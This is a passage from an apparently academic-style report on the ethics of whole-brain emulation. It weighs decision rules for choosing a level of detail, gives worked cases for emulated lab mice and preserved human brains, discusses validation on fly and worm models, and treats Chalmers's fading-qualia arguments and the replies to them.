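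Even people with a stake in emulation don't agree about what it would achieve. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans for possible revival. The respondents thought emulation was the method most likely to be developed first for people preserved with today's techniques, but they were divided on whether it would be genuine revival. At most, the surveys make 0.90 a reasonable upper end for the builder's ceiling, and they help very little with the steps below it.

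### Whether such numbers are too arbitrary to use

The 0.35 at level 4 is a guess, and a builder could as easily have written 0.25, but the two decimal places make it look like a finding. A company that sells uploads, or a laboratory that hurts emulated mice, could also choose whichever numbers suit it.

The published models have the same weakness. Sandberg says his inputs are "the author's own guesses". He first assumed that progress in computing would level off, and when he fitted a steady exponential trend instead, the median arrival date moved from 2064 to 2115. Shiller and colleagues call their prior largely arbitrary, and chose it partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. Roughly speaking, their evidence multiplies the odds that a chicken is conscious by 4.8, so a starting probability of 50% would rise to 83%, and one of 1% would rise to about 5%.

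The usual reply is that a model can be informative even if no single number in it can be trusted, because one can change the inputs and see which results hold. Shiller and colleagues tried several priors and found that the order of the systems generally stayed the same, with humans above chickens. That is mostly to be expected, because if all systems start from the same prior, Bayes' rule more or less guarantees that the one with the stronger evidence ends up with the higher probability. A harder test is to change how strongly each piece of evidence counts. When Shiller and colleagues simplified their scale of evidential strength, the results pointed in the same direction but were much less extreme for the systems that had moved furthest from the prior.

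A builder can run a similar test on the four curves above: the first illustration, the sceptic's, the functionalist's, and the one from Sandberg's draws. The chance of consciousness at level 4 varies widely across them, from 0.10 to 0.80, but the curves still rule out some claims. A company can't promise its customers that a level 6 copy would be conscious, because on every curve there is at least a 0.10 chance that it wouldn't be. A laboratory also can't assume that a level 4 mouse has no experiences, since even the sceptic puts the chance at 0.10.

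The curves can also rule out some choices of level. Suppose a level 5 model is only a third as likely to work as a level 4 one, because the builder would have to guess so many of its parameters. To give the better chance of consciousness, it would have to be at least 0.45 times as likely to work on the Sandberg curve, 0.67 times on the sceptic's, 0.82 times on the first illustration and 0.91 times on the functionalist's. One third is below all four thresholds, so level 4 is the better choice on every curve. If the level 5 model were three quarters as likely to work, it would be the better choice on the Sandberg and sceptic's curves but not on the other two, and the builder would have to decide which credences to believe.

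A test like this covers only the credences someone thought to include. The functionalist who agrees with Mandelbaum, with 0.20 at level 4 and a ceiling of 0.90, would still prefer a model fine enough to reach that ceiling even if it were only a third as likely to work. A third of 0.90 is 0.30, which is still more than 0.20. Ruling out that choice requires an argument against Mandelbaum's view, which varying the numbers can't provide.

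## Rules for choosing a level, applied to two cases

Two builders who agree on every probability can still choose different levels of detail if they use different rules for turning probabilities into a decision. Philosophers and engineers have proposed at least five such rules. These rules lead to different choices for an emulated mouse used in drug tests and for the preserved brain of a person who hoped to wake up as an emulation.

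### Maximising expected value

A builder who follows this rule multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The best reason for the rule is that it accounts for both probability and scale. A 10% chance of hurting a mouse counts for less than a 90% chance, and hurting a thousand mice counts for more than hurting one.

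Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow very fast. They imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Someone simply maximising expected welfare would then prefer the digital minds even if there were only a 1% chance that they were conscious, provided their lives would be as good as the human's.

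Many people find this kind of conclusion unacceptable. Robert Nozick's "utility monster" gains so much from every sacrifice that the rule seems to require everyone else to give up everything for it. Similarly, if the money for emulating one dead person could pay for ten thousand happy emulations of somebody else, a simple maximiser would emulate the other person instead.

The usual remedy is to add rights that nobody may override just because the total would be higher. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, warn that this helps only partly, because any ethics that sometimes permits harming one being to prevent greater suffering elsewhere will give extra weight to beings that can suffer more. Still, a builder can first decide whom they have obligations to and what they may not do, then maximise only among the remaining options. The two cases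 below use this limited version of the rule.

### The coarsest level that serves the purpose

A builder has good reason to leave out detail that an experiment doesn't need, because it costs money and may add a risk of suffering. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that there may be less excuse for harming digital minds than for harming animals, because it may be easier to design digital minds that achieve the same goals without suffering.

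It is hard to know how much detail the purpose requires. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe how modellers start with a neuron of thousands of compartments and merge them into fewer, checking that the cell still responds properly to its inputs. Errors grow gradually as compartments are merged, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. The number depends partly on which inputs the modellers test. A neuron that they simplified using ordinary inputs might respond wrongly to the drug that the experiment is meant to study.

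A defender of the rule can answer that the modellers should then test the simplified neuron with drugs whose effects they already know. This works when the purpose is something they can measure. If the purpose is to give a dead person new experiences, there is no such test, and the builder doesn't know the coarsest level that would achieve it.

### The finest level the budget allows

Linssen and Koene come closest to defending this rule. They want builders to get the highest "fidelity" they can for a given cost, where fidelity means how closely the emulation's behaviour matches the original's. Their best reason is that small omissions can add up. Geneticists have linked hundreds of places in the human genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. One gene, COMT, codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain, and researchers have associated a common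 variant with better working memory. An emulation might seem normal without one such mechanism but be a noticeably different person without hundreds of them.

But the finest level isn't always the one with the highest fidelity. Software advances a simulated brain in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. Linssen and Koene report that steps that are too long make neurons fire in sync when they shouldn't. A builder who used long steps to make level 6 feasible could therefore create false synchrony, which would be especially bad if consciousness depends on timing. Fidelity also concerns behaviour, and Linssen and Koene assume that emulation is feasible and set aside the debate about consciousness.

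The rule still holds if "finest" means the most accurate model the money can buy, whatever its level. Even then, people who could afford only a poor emulation might have to live with a mental impairment. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest a legal minimum for fidelity, similar to a human right. They add that an operator could be liable if running someone at too low a fidelity for a long time damaged them. A legal minimum would protect people who want to be emulated, but it wouldn't help a laboratory mouse, which may suffer more in a more realistic emulation.

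### Avoiding the uncertain middle

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a machine that professes love for its friends and says "ow!" when someone strikes its toe. The best-informed experts can't agree on whether it feels anything. If people wrongly conclude that it doesn't, they may commit slavery and murder without realising it, while the opposite mistake may lead them to sacrifice human interests for something that has no interests.

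They recommend that a society able to build such machines consider an "Excluded Middle Policy" of creating only AIs "whose moral status is clear, one way or the other". The policy is attractive because it avoids both disasters without requiring anyone to know which theory of consciousness is true. They also mention a one-sided version by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who would build only robots too unsophisticated for their "enslavement" to be wrong.

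Builders of brain emulations want to work at the middle levels of detail, where it is uncertain whether the system would be conscious. The workshop's consensus was that an emulation needs level 4, 5 or 6, and on the first illustrative curve the chance of consciousness at those levels is 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. A coarser system may clearly not be conscious, but it probably wouldn't emulate a particular brain. A finer one would still be an unclear case if substrate views deserve any real weight, because more detail can't remove the doubt they raise.

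Someone could defend the policy by arguing against the substrate views. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate human emulation would be conscious. They think a good theory should help explain why people have the concept of consciousness and talk about it, and they reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have almost any amount of consciousness, whatever its functions. An accurate emulation would talk about its experiences for the same functional reasons as the original. This is a reason to raise the ceiling of 0.60, but it doesn't refute integrated information theory. Tononi could reply that a human's words come from a conscious cause-effect structure, and that the computer produces the same words differently.

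Builders could also change the hardware. Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy covers artificially grown biological systems and artificial brains as well as software, and some of these might be clearly conscious. But for software on ordinary computers, the policy currently amounts to Bryson's version, in which builders make only systems that clearly aren't conscious.

### Building nothing that might suffer

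Metzinger's proposed ban goes further because it would also rule out systems that are clearly conscious. He bases it on the risk of enormous unnoticed suffering. A badly built mouse emulation could be in constant pain and then be copied a million times, while an emulated mouse that is never built isn't deprived of anything.

A ban would also harm real animals if emulations would have spared them. Chomanski objects that outlawing emulation would give up any such benefits and could create black markets run by unscrupulous people. Metzinger's side can reply that a laboratory can use only as many real mice as it can breed and house, but can copy an emulated mouse almost without limit.

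A ban on everything that might suffer needs a threshold for "might". Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be slightly conscious, so without a threshold the ban could cover a great deal of ordinary software. With a threshold, the ban's supporters have to estimate probabilities like everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman propose the milder rule of trying to avoid creating a mind that is *likely* to be miserable. They would apply it even if the mind approved of having been created, since its makers could have designed it to approve.

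### A mouse for drug tests

If a laboratory wants to test a new drug on an emulated mouse, the minimum level of detail depends on where the drug acts. On the scale in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, a drug that blocks an ion channel needs level 5, one that slows the removal of serotonin needs level 6, and one that switches genes on needs level 7.

The laboratory could put a drug's effect into a coarser model by hand, for example by weakening certain synapses by 20%. But it would have to know the effect beforehand, and the model could show only the consequences of that effect. Even a level 5 model, the right minimum here, doesn't contain the drug's molecules, so someone would have to measure in a dish how strongly they block the channel. The model would also miss any side effect that arises from a process it leaves out.

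The roadmap allows an emulation to model different parts of the brain at different levels of detail. The laboratory could therefore model the drug's targets at level 5 and simplify the rest, as long as the simplified parts still responded correctly.

Suppose the laboratory plans 1,000 runs of a whole mouse brain for a drug that acts on ion channels. The table uses the first illustrative curve and the roadmap's printed computing totals. It includes levels 3 and 4 for comparison, although they are too coarse for this drug.

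| Level | Chance that such an emulation is conscious | Expected conscious runs out of 1,000 | Runs for the price of 1,000 at level 5 | Expected conscious runs at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 100 | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| 4 | 0.45 | 450 | 10 million | 4.5 million |
| 5 | 0.55 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 |

All 1,000 runs use the same kind of emulation, so there is a 45% chance that all the mice are conscious and a 55% chance that none are. The expected number of conscious runs is 450, but the actual number would be either 0 or 1,000. The figures also depend on every run adding experience. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. Anyone who disagrees might count identical runs only once, but runs with different doses wouldn't be identical.

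If the number of runs stays at 1,000, moving from level 5 to level 4 lowers the expected number of conscious runs by 100. Staying at level 5 and cancelling 200 runs lowers it by 110. If the laboratory moves to level 4 and spends the same budget on more runs, the expected number rises from 550 to 4.5 million.

This doesn't depend on the uncertain ratio of 10,000 level 4 runs to each level 5 run. If the ratio were only 13, the same budget would still allow 13,000 runs at level 4, of which an expected 5,850 would be conscious. Level 4 becomes worse once the laboratory does 22% more runs with it (0.55 ÷ 0.45 = 1.22). Even without extra runs, it is worse if a conscious level 4 mouse would suffer more than 1.22 times as much as a level 5 one, which is possible if the missing detail leaves it damaged. So a cap on runs matters more than the choice between these levels.

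The cost of the scan would make any cap on runs harder to keep. Schons cites a 2023 report in which the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse wiring diagram would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the tracing. That is at least $7 million a run over 1,000 runs, but only $720 to $2,130 a run over ten million. Better software may make the checking much cheaper, but whoever pays for a scan will still want to use it often.

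The scientific value of extra runs falls quickly. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 times as many runs make a result only 100 times as precise. These runs would also all be of the same mouse, so the laboratory would learn nothing from them about how mice differ, which it needs to know to test a drug.

The laboratory can set the cap by comparing the emulations with the real mice they would replace. Suppose, for illustration, that a real mouse has a 0.90 chance of being conscious and that an emulated mouse, if conscious, would suffer as much as a real one. Replacing 1,000 real mice then spares an expected 900 conscious animals. The expected number of conscious emulated mice stays below 900 if the laboratory does fewer than about 1,640 runs at level 5, or 2,000 at level 4.

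The cap should count hours of experience in the emulation's own time, because a laboratory could stay within a cap of 1,000 runs while making each run last for years. Virtual painkillers could reduce the harm in each hour, unless the drug being tested is itself a painkiller.

Somebody would have to enforce the cap. Chomanski doubts that existing animal law would be a good model, since the American Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give them a reason to look for abuse, but he admits it would also give them a financial interest in abuse happening.

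### A preserved human brain

Now suppose a person had their brain preserved in the hope of waking up as an emulation. Engineers can run it at level 4 today, and level 5 will be affordable in 14 years, the gap between the two levels in the roadmap's faster projection. Scanning destroys the brain. Assume for now that the engineers can use the scan only once, so they must choose between level 4 now and level 5 later.

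On the first illustrative curve, level 5 adds 0.10 to the chance of experience, raising it from 0.45 to 0.55. But something could happen to the brain in the meantime, such as a fire or the bankruptcy of the company storing it. If the risk of losing it is 1% a year, the chance that it lasts 14 years is 0.99¹⁴, or 0.87. Waiting then gives:

0.55 × 0.87 = 0.48

That is slightly better than 0.45. Waiting becomes the worse choice once the yearly risk exceeds about 1.4%. In general, if F(4) and F(5) are the chances at the two levels and T is the number of years between them, waiting is better when the yearly risk is below:

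1 − (F(4) ÷ F(5))^(1/T)

The gap is 26 years on the roadmap's slower projection, which turned out to be more accurate. A 1% yearly risk then reduces the value of waiting to 0.42, so running the brain at level 4 is the better choice. The choice also depends on whose probabilities the engineers use.

| Illustrative curve | Highest yearly risk at which waiting is better, 14-year gap | The same, 26-year gap |
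|---|---|---|
| First illustration | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Sceptic | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Functionalist | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Sandberg's draws, with a ceiling of 0.60 | More than 5% | About 3% |

The sceptic should be more willing to wait than the functionalist, even though the sceptic expects less from emulation. Level 5 raises the sceptic's chance by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, but the functionalist's by only a tenth, from 0.80 to 0.88. The functionalist already has a good chance at level 4, and waiting would risk that for a small improvement.

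These figures apply only if both models work as intended, and they leave out anything scientists might learn in the meantime. If 14 more years of research showed that level 4 was enough, or that no software was, the person's representatives would be glad to have waited.

### Running the same scan again

The calculation changes if the engineers keep the scan, because they can run it at level 4 today and at level 5 when they can afford to. The second run adds only the 0.10 chance that level 5 is enough and level 4 isn't. They can also copy the data to several places, which should make it much safer than a single brain in storage. Suppose this reduces the yearly risk to 0.1%.

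| Plan | Calculation | Chance of at least one conscious run |
|---|---|---|
| Scan now, run at level 4 and discard the scan | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Store the brain for 14 years, then scan it and run it at level 5 | 0.55 × 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Scan now, run at level 4, and run again at level 5 in 14 years, with a 1% yearly risk to the data | 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Scan now, copy the data and run it only at level 5, with a 0.1% yearly risk | 0.55 × 0.986 | 0.54 |

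The last two plans are better than storing the brain, but they work only if today's scan records what a level 5 model needs. If it leaves out the ion channels, as an electron microscope scan largely would, the engineers are back to choosing between 0.45 and 0.48. The scan is the decision they can't undo, so its quality matters more than how soon they run the emulation.

If the data is safely copied, adding a level 4 run to the last plan raises the chance of survival by less than 0.01. The person would wake up 14 years sooner if the run worked, but they could also wake up in serious distress. Suppose this would happen to one in five conscious level 4 emulations. With a 0.45 chance that the emulation is conscious, the chance of serious distress is 0.45 × 0.20, or 0.09, which is far more than the early run adds to the chance of survival. Engineers could limit the harm by pausing the emulation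 at the first sign of distress.

An early run also creates someone whom the engineers can't simply replace. By the time level 5 is ready, the level 4 person may have 14 years of new memories. A fresh run from the original scan would have none of them, so there would be two people with the same past up to the scan. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the field's main ethical problems. MercatorNet questions whether repeatedly deleting copies respects their dignity.

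Someone who brings a conscious person into existence takes on responsibilities towards that person, so the engineers couldn't justify deleting the level 4 person by saying that it would never have existed if they hadn't planned to delete it later. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject this kind of reasoning with the example of a couple who have a son, raise him happily for eight years and then painlessly kill him because they would rather buy a boat. The couple can't defend the killing by saying that they wouldn't have had him if they had known they would be supporting him until he was eighteen.

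Upgrading the emulation while it runs could avoid the problem. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could replace all the simulated neurons of one type with more detailed versions, one brain region at a time. The person would keep their memories if the new neurons preserved the strengths of the old connections. Nobody has tried this, and replacing parts of a running mind could damage it, so the engineers should save a backup before each change.

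### Where the rules part

The table shows what each rule recommends, using the first illustrative curve.

| Rule | Mouse, for a drug that acts on ion channels | Preserved human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, within limits | Level 5 with a cap on runs, if the benefits outweigh the expected suffering | Make a detailed scan, copy it and wait for level 5. If only a coarse scan is possible, compare the yearly risk with 1.4% |
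| Coarsest level that serves the purpose | Level 5 where the drug acts, and coarser elsewhere if the results stay accurate | No definite answer, because nobody knows which level is enough for experience |
| Finest level the budget allows | Level 5 or finer, with as few runs as that requires | Level 4 now if nothing finer is affordable, and finer versions later |
| Avoid the uncertain middle | No whole-brain emulation at the level the test needs | No run until its moral status would be clear |
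| Build nothing that might suffer | No run | No run |

The first three rules can all lead to level 5 for the mouse, so they differ mostly on the number of runs. Of the three, only the expected-value rule gives a reason to cap that number. A laboratory could follow the coarsest-level rule perfectly and still run ten million mouse emulations, so anyone who adopts that rule should also limit the total hours of experience.

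Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy of avoiding systems with unclear moral status and Metzinger's ban on building anything that might suffer both forbid the mouse emulation. If a mouse emulation ran on brain-like hardware and everyone agreed it was conscious, Metzinger's ban would still forbid it, but Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy would permit it, because its status would be clear and its makers would know that they owed it care.

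These two prohibitions are harder to justify in the human case. If we don't emulate a mouse, no emulated mouse is worse off, but a preserved human brain belonged to someone who wanted to wake up. If each preserved brain had a 1% risk of being lost each year, half would be gone after 69 years. If emulation would have worked, refusing to emulate these people lets them die when engineers could have saved them. The Excluded Middle Policy is partly meant to prevent disasters in which people wrongly deny that someone is conscious, and this could be one of those disasters.

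Unlike the mouse, the person can also accept the risk for themselves. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, especially if somebody has engineered the consent, or if one unusually compliant individual copies itself into a vast exploited workforce. Neither problem arises when an adult asks for a single emulation of their own brain. A strict ban is therefore harder to justify for the person than for the mouse, provided the person knew they might wake up damaged or not at all.

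If the engineers can make a detailed scan, expected value and the two prohibitions lead to nearly the same decisions for the next 14 years, since none of them supports a level 4 run. Once level 5 is available, someone maximising expected value would run the emulation, with a 0.55 chance that it has experiences, while someone following either prohibition would leave the data in storage, possibly forever.

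## Testing whether the chosen level is enough

Experiments can show whether an emulation built at the chosen level works like the brain it copies. Testing whether the emulation has experiences is much harder, because a working copy of a person will say that it is conscious whether or not it is.

### Removing detail until something changes

Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then testing how far researchers can depart from it before the effects become noticeable. Any detail researchers can remove without a noticeable effect is irrelevant to the larger-scale behaviour they are studying.

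Suppose the reference model is a small piece of mouse cortex at level 6. Researchers first check it against real tissue, then replace the concentrations of one neurotransmitter with a formula for its effect on synapses and give both versions the same inputs. Even two runs of the reference model will have neurons firing at different moments if their random noise differs, so the researchers measure how much it varies between runs and use that as the standard. If its firing rates typically vary by 4%, a simplified version that differs from it by 4% has lost nothing that this measure can detect. If the difference is 15%, the simplification has lost something, and the researchers restore the concentrations.

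Nobody can make such an isolated change in living tissue, but a programmer can do it with a few lines of code.

The method has limits. Researchers can test only the details that the reference model contains, so they can't use a model without glia to show that glia are unnecessary. Removing mechanisms one at a time can also mislead them. If two mechanisms each keep a circuit's activity steady, removing either one may have no effect, and researchers could conclude that neither matters even though the circuit fails without both. A simplified model may also pass every test on a resting brain but fail when the animal is frightened, as the level 4 emulation without noradrenaline did in the earlier example.

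Errors can also enter when software turns a scan into a wiring diagram. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this step on "phantom datasets", for which researchers already know the correct wiring. The program NETMORPH grows virtual neurons and connects them into a network. Researchers can cut this network into virtual slices, give them to the reconstruction software, and compare its output with the original network.

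Coarsening an emulation of a whole animal's brain would raise the ethical problem that the test is meant to help with. The reference model would be the version most likely to feel something, and researchers would be deliberately making damaged copies of it. They can avoid most of the problem by working with small pieces of tissue, keeping runs short and testing whole brains last.

### What the fly and worm models show

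No one has a gold standard model of a whole brain, so researchers compare their models with living animals. The best-known recent success is a model of an adult fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues describe it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

The neurons are a very simple type called "leaky integrate-and-fire". Each has a voltage that rises or falls as signals arrive and leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The model takes its connections from the wiring diagram and treats each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory according to the neurotransmitter it releases. This makes it a simple level 4 model.

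Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons and recorded which others became active. The model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would activate the muscles of the mouthparts, which the researchers tested by switching on neurons with light in living flies. The model also gave good predictions for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

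These results are good evidence that feeding and grooming circuits don't need much detail below level 4. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the fly, because both behaviours run along fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle, and the tests mostly concerned which neurons respond rather than how behaviour changes over hours as the fly learns, tires or gets hungry. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, say that brain models in general still largely leave out neuromodulation.

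The worm *C. elegans* has about 400 times fewer neurons, yet OpenWorm still hasn't fully emulated it. Birch partly blames a lack of money, but even a better-funded level 4 model wouldn't capture how the worm steers towards a smell. Inside a single neuron, one part of the axon (the fibre that carries signals away from the cell) tracks the position of the head as it sweeps from side to side, while another part tracks the strength of the smell. A point neuron can't combine the two signals this way, and Birch concludes that a full emulation would have to include detail below the level of the neuron.

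A small brain doesn't necessarily need less detail than a large one. An animal with only 302 neurons may need each of them to do several jobs. A level of detail that passes in flies could still fail in mice, so the builder has to repeat the test for each species.

Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that some worm models reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body. For the fly, they cited whole-brain models that reproduce known circuit activity. They added that modellers don't yet routinely connect brain models to bodies and surroundings.

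A simulated fly can walk realistically even if its brain model doesn't directly control its legs. Its makers may have trained a separate program to move the legs, and use the brain model only to tell that program when to walk, turn or groom. The lifelike walk would then be evidence that the training worked. When a company announces that it has uploaded a fly, the most important details are which movements come from the copied wiring and whether the simulated fly still responds correctly when someone silences a neuron or changes its surroundings. A published comparison with living flies can show this, as it did for the feeding circuit, but a video can't.

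Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations. The first shared benchmarks test how well a model predicts an animal's future brain activity from its past activity and its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues also call for tests of behaviour and of responses to deliberate interference. The data for a complete comparison doesn't exist yet either, because nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

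### Why the tests should reach inside

Interference matters because two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons. Kanai and Ma show this with a system of two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. An outside observer sees only x.

If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and the input stays at 0, the observer sees 0, 1, 0, 1. A lookup table of stored outputs produces the same sequence. But if an experimenter sets y to 0 in the real system at the start, x stays at 0 from then on. The table has no y, so the experimenter can't make the same change there.

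A good test of an emulation makes the same internal change to the model and the animal, such as silencing a particular neuron, and checks whether both respond in the same way. A model that passes many such tests probably produces its behavior through the same mechanisms as the animal, which distinguishes an emulation from a simulation.

An example shows how much a builder who cares about experience can learn from these tests. The builder in the earlier illustration was 80% sure that a level 4 emulation would work properly. Suppose a working emulation has a 95% chance of passing a set of these tests, and one that doesn't work has a 20% chance.

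| Result | Chance that the emulation works | Chance that it is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.80 | 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 |
| It passes | 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.04) = 0.95 | 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43 |
| It fails | 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.20 | 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 |

Further tests could raise the chance of consciousness close to 0.45 but not above it, because they give no evidence about whether a perfect level 4 emulation would be conscious.

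Asking the emulation whether it is conscious doesn't help either. If it copies the original's firing accurately, it will say the same things at level 4 or level 6 and on any hardware, whether or not they are true. Its testimony would be informative only if it said nothing about experience when the original had said a lot, because that would show that the copying had gone wrong.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

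The philosopher David Chalmers tries to overcome this limit by argument. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects that connects its inputs, internal states and outputs, and it is fine-grained enough when it determines everything the system can do. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

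The fading qualia argument starts from the assumption that the principle is false, and that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same organisation, would feel nothing. In the thought experiment, the brain becomes the copy as its neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. Experience is present at the start and gone by the end, so it either vanishes suddenly, in which case a single neuron makes the difference between a full inner life and nothing, or fades gradually.

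Chalmers gives the name Joe to someone partway through the replacement. If the experience fades, Joe might tell his friends at a football match about the bright red and yellow shirts while experiencing only tepid pink and murky brown, or something fainter still. He would be rational, attentive and thinking normally, yet completely wrong about what he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience doesn't fade, and that the silicon copy has it too.

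This leaves open that the copy might have different experiences, perhaps seeing blue where the original sees red. The dancing qualia argument addresses this possibility. If it were true, somewhere along the series there would have to be two brains that differ only in one modest region but have noticeably different experiences. If the silicon version of that region were installed in a person's head next to the original, with a switch between them, each flip would change the person's experience from red to blue or back. Because the organisation stays the same, the person would never notice, even while staring at an apple and flipping the switch repeatedly. Chalmers thinks this is also too implausible to accept.

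Chalmers's conclusion is about how the world probably works. He doesn't claim that fading or dancing qualia would be a contradiction, so a critic can reject his conclusion by making one of these cases seem less strange.

### Replies to the replacement arguments

Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that a person might easily miss the change. Noticing an experience requires a brain process that may depend on signals from the region where the experience arises. If the region at the back of the brain changes but sends exactly the same signals to the front, it isn't absurd that the person would fail to notice a real difference through introspection.

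A related objection is that the argument relies on the testimony it was meant to replace. A sceptic doesn't believe the finished silicon copy when it says it sees red. Joe's brain is half silicon, and his reports come from the same organisation as the copy's, so it is unclear why a sceptic should believe him. People may be reliable about their own experience in normal life but not while someone is swapping parts of their brain.

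John Searle describes a more dramatic version, which Bostrom (2006) quotes in *Quantity of experience*. As the chips go in, the patient realises that they are going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. This version is harder to defend than Schwitzgebel's because the patient has formed a new belief, "I'm going blind", although the brain's organisation has not changed. Anyone who thinks beliefs depend on the role they play, as Mandelbaum does, should doubt that this could happen.

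Bostrom replies that experience could fade in quantity without changing in quality. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asks what happens if its parts are unreliable. In his example, one kind of logic gate gives the right output with probability 0.99 and otherwise the wrong one. A program that used such gates a thousand times would run without error about once in 23,000 attempts. In an error-free run, every part does what it should, so the run looks just like one on a reliable computer.

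Bostrom considers a series of computers whose parts range from perfectly reliable to completely random, looking only at the runs that happen to come out right. The reliable computer runs the program, but the random one doesn't, because its states match the program's only by chance. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one exact degree of reliability at which experience appears. He suggests instead that the amount of experience varies smoothly, so a system between the two extremes might contain 0.85 of a mind.

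A person with 0.85 of an experience of red would see exactly the same red, not pink. There would be less of the experience in the sense that one person in pain is less pain than two people in the same pain. If Joe's experience faded like this, he wouldn't be mistaken about its quality, because that wouldn't have changed.

Bostrom says that this undermines one argument for organisational invariance but doesn't show that the principle is false. In his example, the quantity of experience falls because the parts become unreliable, but the chips in Joe's head are as reliable as the neurons they replace. A sceptic who thinks silicon reduces the quantity of experience therefore needs another reason why it would.

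Substrate theorists can accept the replacement argument and still deny that software is conscious. Mogensen argues in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle of organisational invariance could hold even if only systems made of neurons, glia and similar materials are conscious. The laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the organisation that consciousness requires. If nobody can make a chip that does everything a neuron does, the series of replacements cannot begin.

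Even if the chips are possible, Joe ends up with billions of them, wired together as his neurons were. That is much more like a neuromorphic computer than a program in a data centre. A follower of integrated information theory could agree that Joe stays conscious, because his new parts constrain one another in the same pattern as his neurons did. To reach an ordinary emulation, someone would have to replace the chips with a shared processor that calculates what each would have done. Chalmers's reasoning could be applied again to this second replacement, but the theory implies that experience would disappear at this stage while the behaviour continued. Its supporters therefore have to accept that a person could be badly wrong about their own experience, an unwelcome consequence that they already accept for emulations.

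Carrying out the replacement could not settle the matter, because the volunteer would report no change at any stage, as both sides predict.

### Which level the argument supports

If Chalmers is right, an emulation is detailed enough for experience if it has all of the brain's behavioural capacities and produces them through the same internal organisation. His argument doesn't require knowing in advance which level that is. If chips with the input and output rules of point neurons would preserve everything the person could do, level 4 is enough. If each chip also has to respond to serotonin or combine signals in separate branches, the emulation needs level 5 or 6.

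The coarsening test would then also test for consciousness, since a level that reproduces the organisation would be enough for both. On the first illustrative curve, the builder gave 0.15 to the possibility that software can be conscious but only at level 5 or 6. If tests show convincingly that a level 4 emulation has all of the original's capacities for the right internal reasons, someone who accepts Chalmers's argument should move that 0.15 to level 4, raising its chance from 0.45 to 0.60. The other 0.40 moves only if the argument also works for ordinary computers. A builder who already considered the argument when choosing the 0.60 shouldn't count it again.

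Chalmers's argument sets a sufficient level of detail for consciousness, but a coarser level might also be enough, since consciousness may need less than the brain's full function. A laboratory therefore can't use the argument to show that a crude emulated mouse feels nothing.

It also applies strictly only to exact copies. The usual definition requires the two systems to pass through matching states at matching times, and an emulation that runs a hundred times slower than a brain doesn't. Real emulations will contain errors as well. Kanai and Ma deal with approximate copies by assuming that experience is stable, meaning that a small change in organisation makes only a small change in experience:

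difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

Tests can help reduce the difference in organisation between the emulation and the brain, but they can't measure L, which is how much a given change in organisation could matter to experience. An emulation that is nearly right has nearly the right experiences if L is modest, but if L is very large, a difference too small for any behavioural test to detect could still matter.

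### Anaesthetics and magnetic pulses

A builder can also check for the kinds of brain activity that accompany consciousness in people, for example by simulating an anaesthetic. The builder changes the emulation only where the drug is known to act, for instance by making certain receptors stay open longer, and watches the rest of the brain. In a good copy, communication between distant areas should break down as it does in a patient, without anyone programming it to. This test is fairer for a level 5 or 6 emulation than for a level 4 one, in which somebody may have to put in the drug's effect on each synapse by hand.

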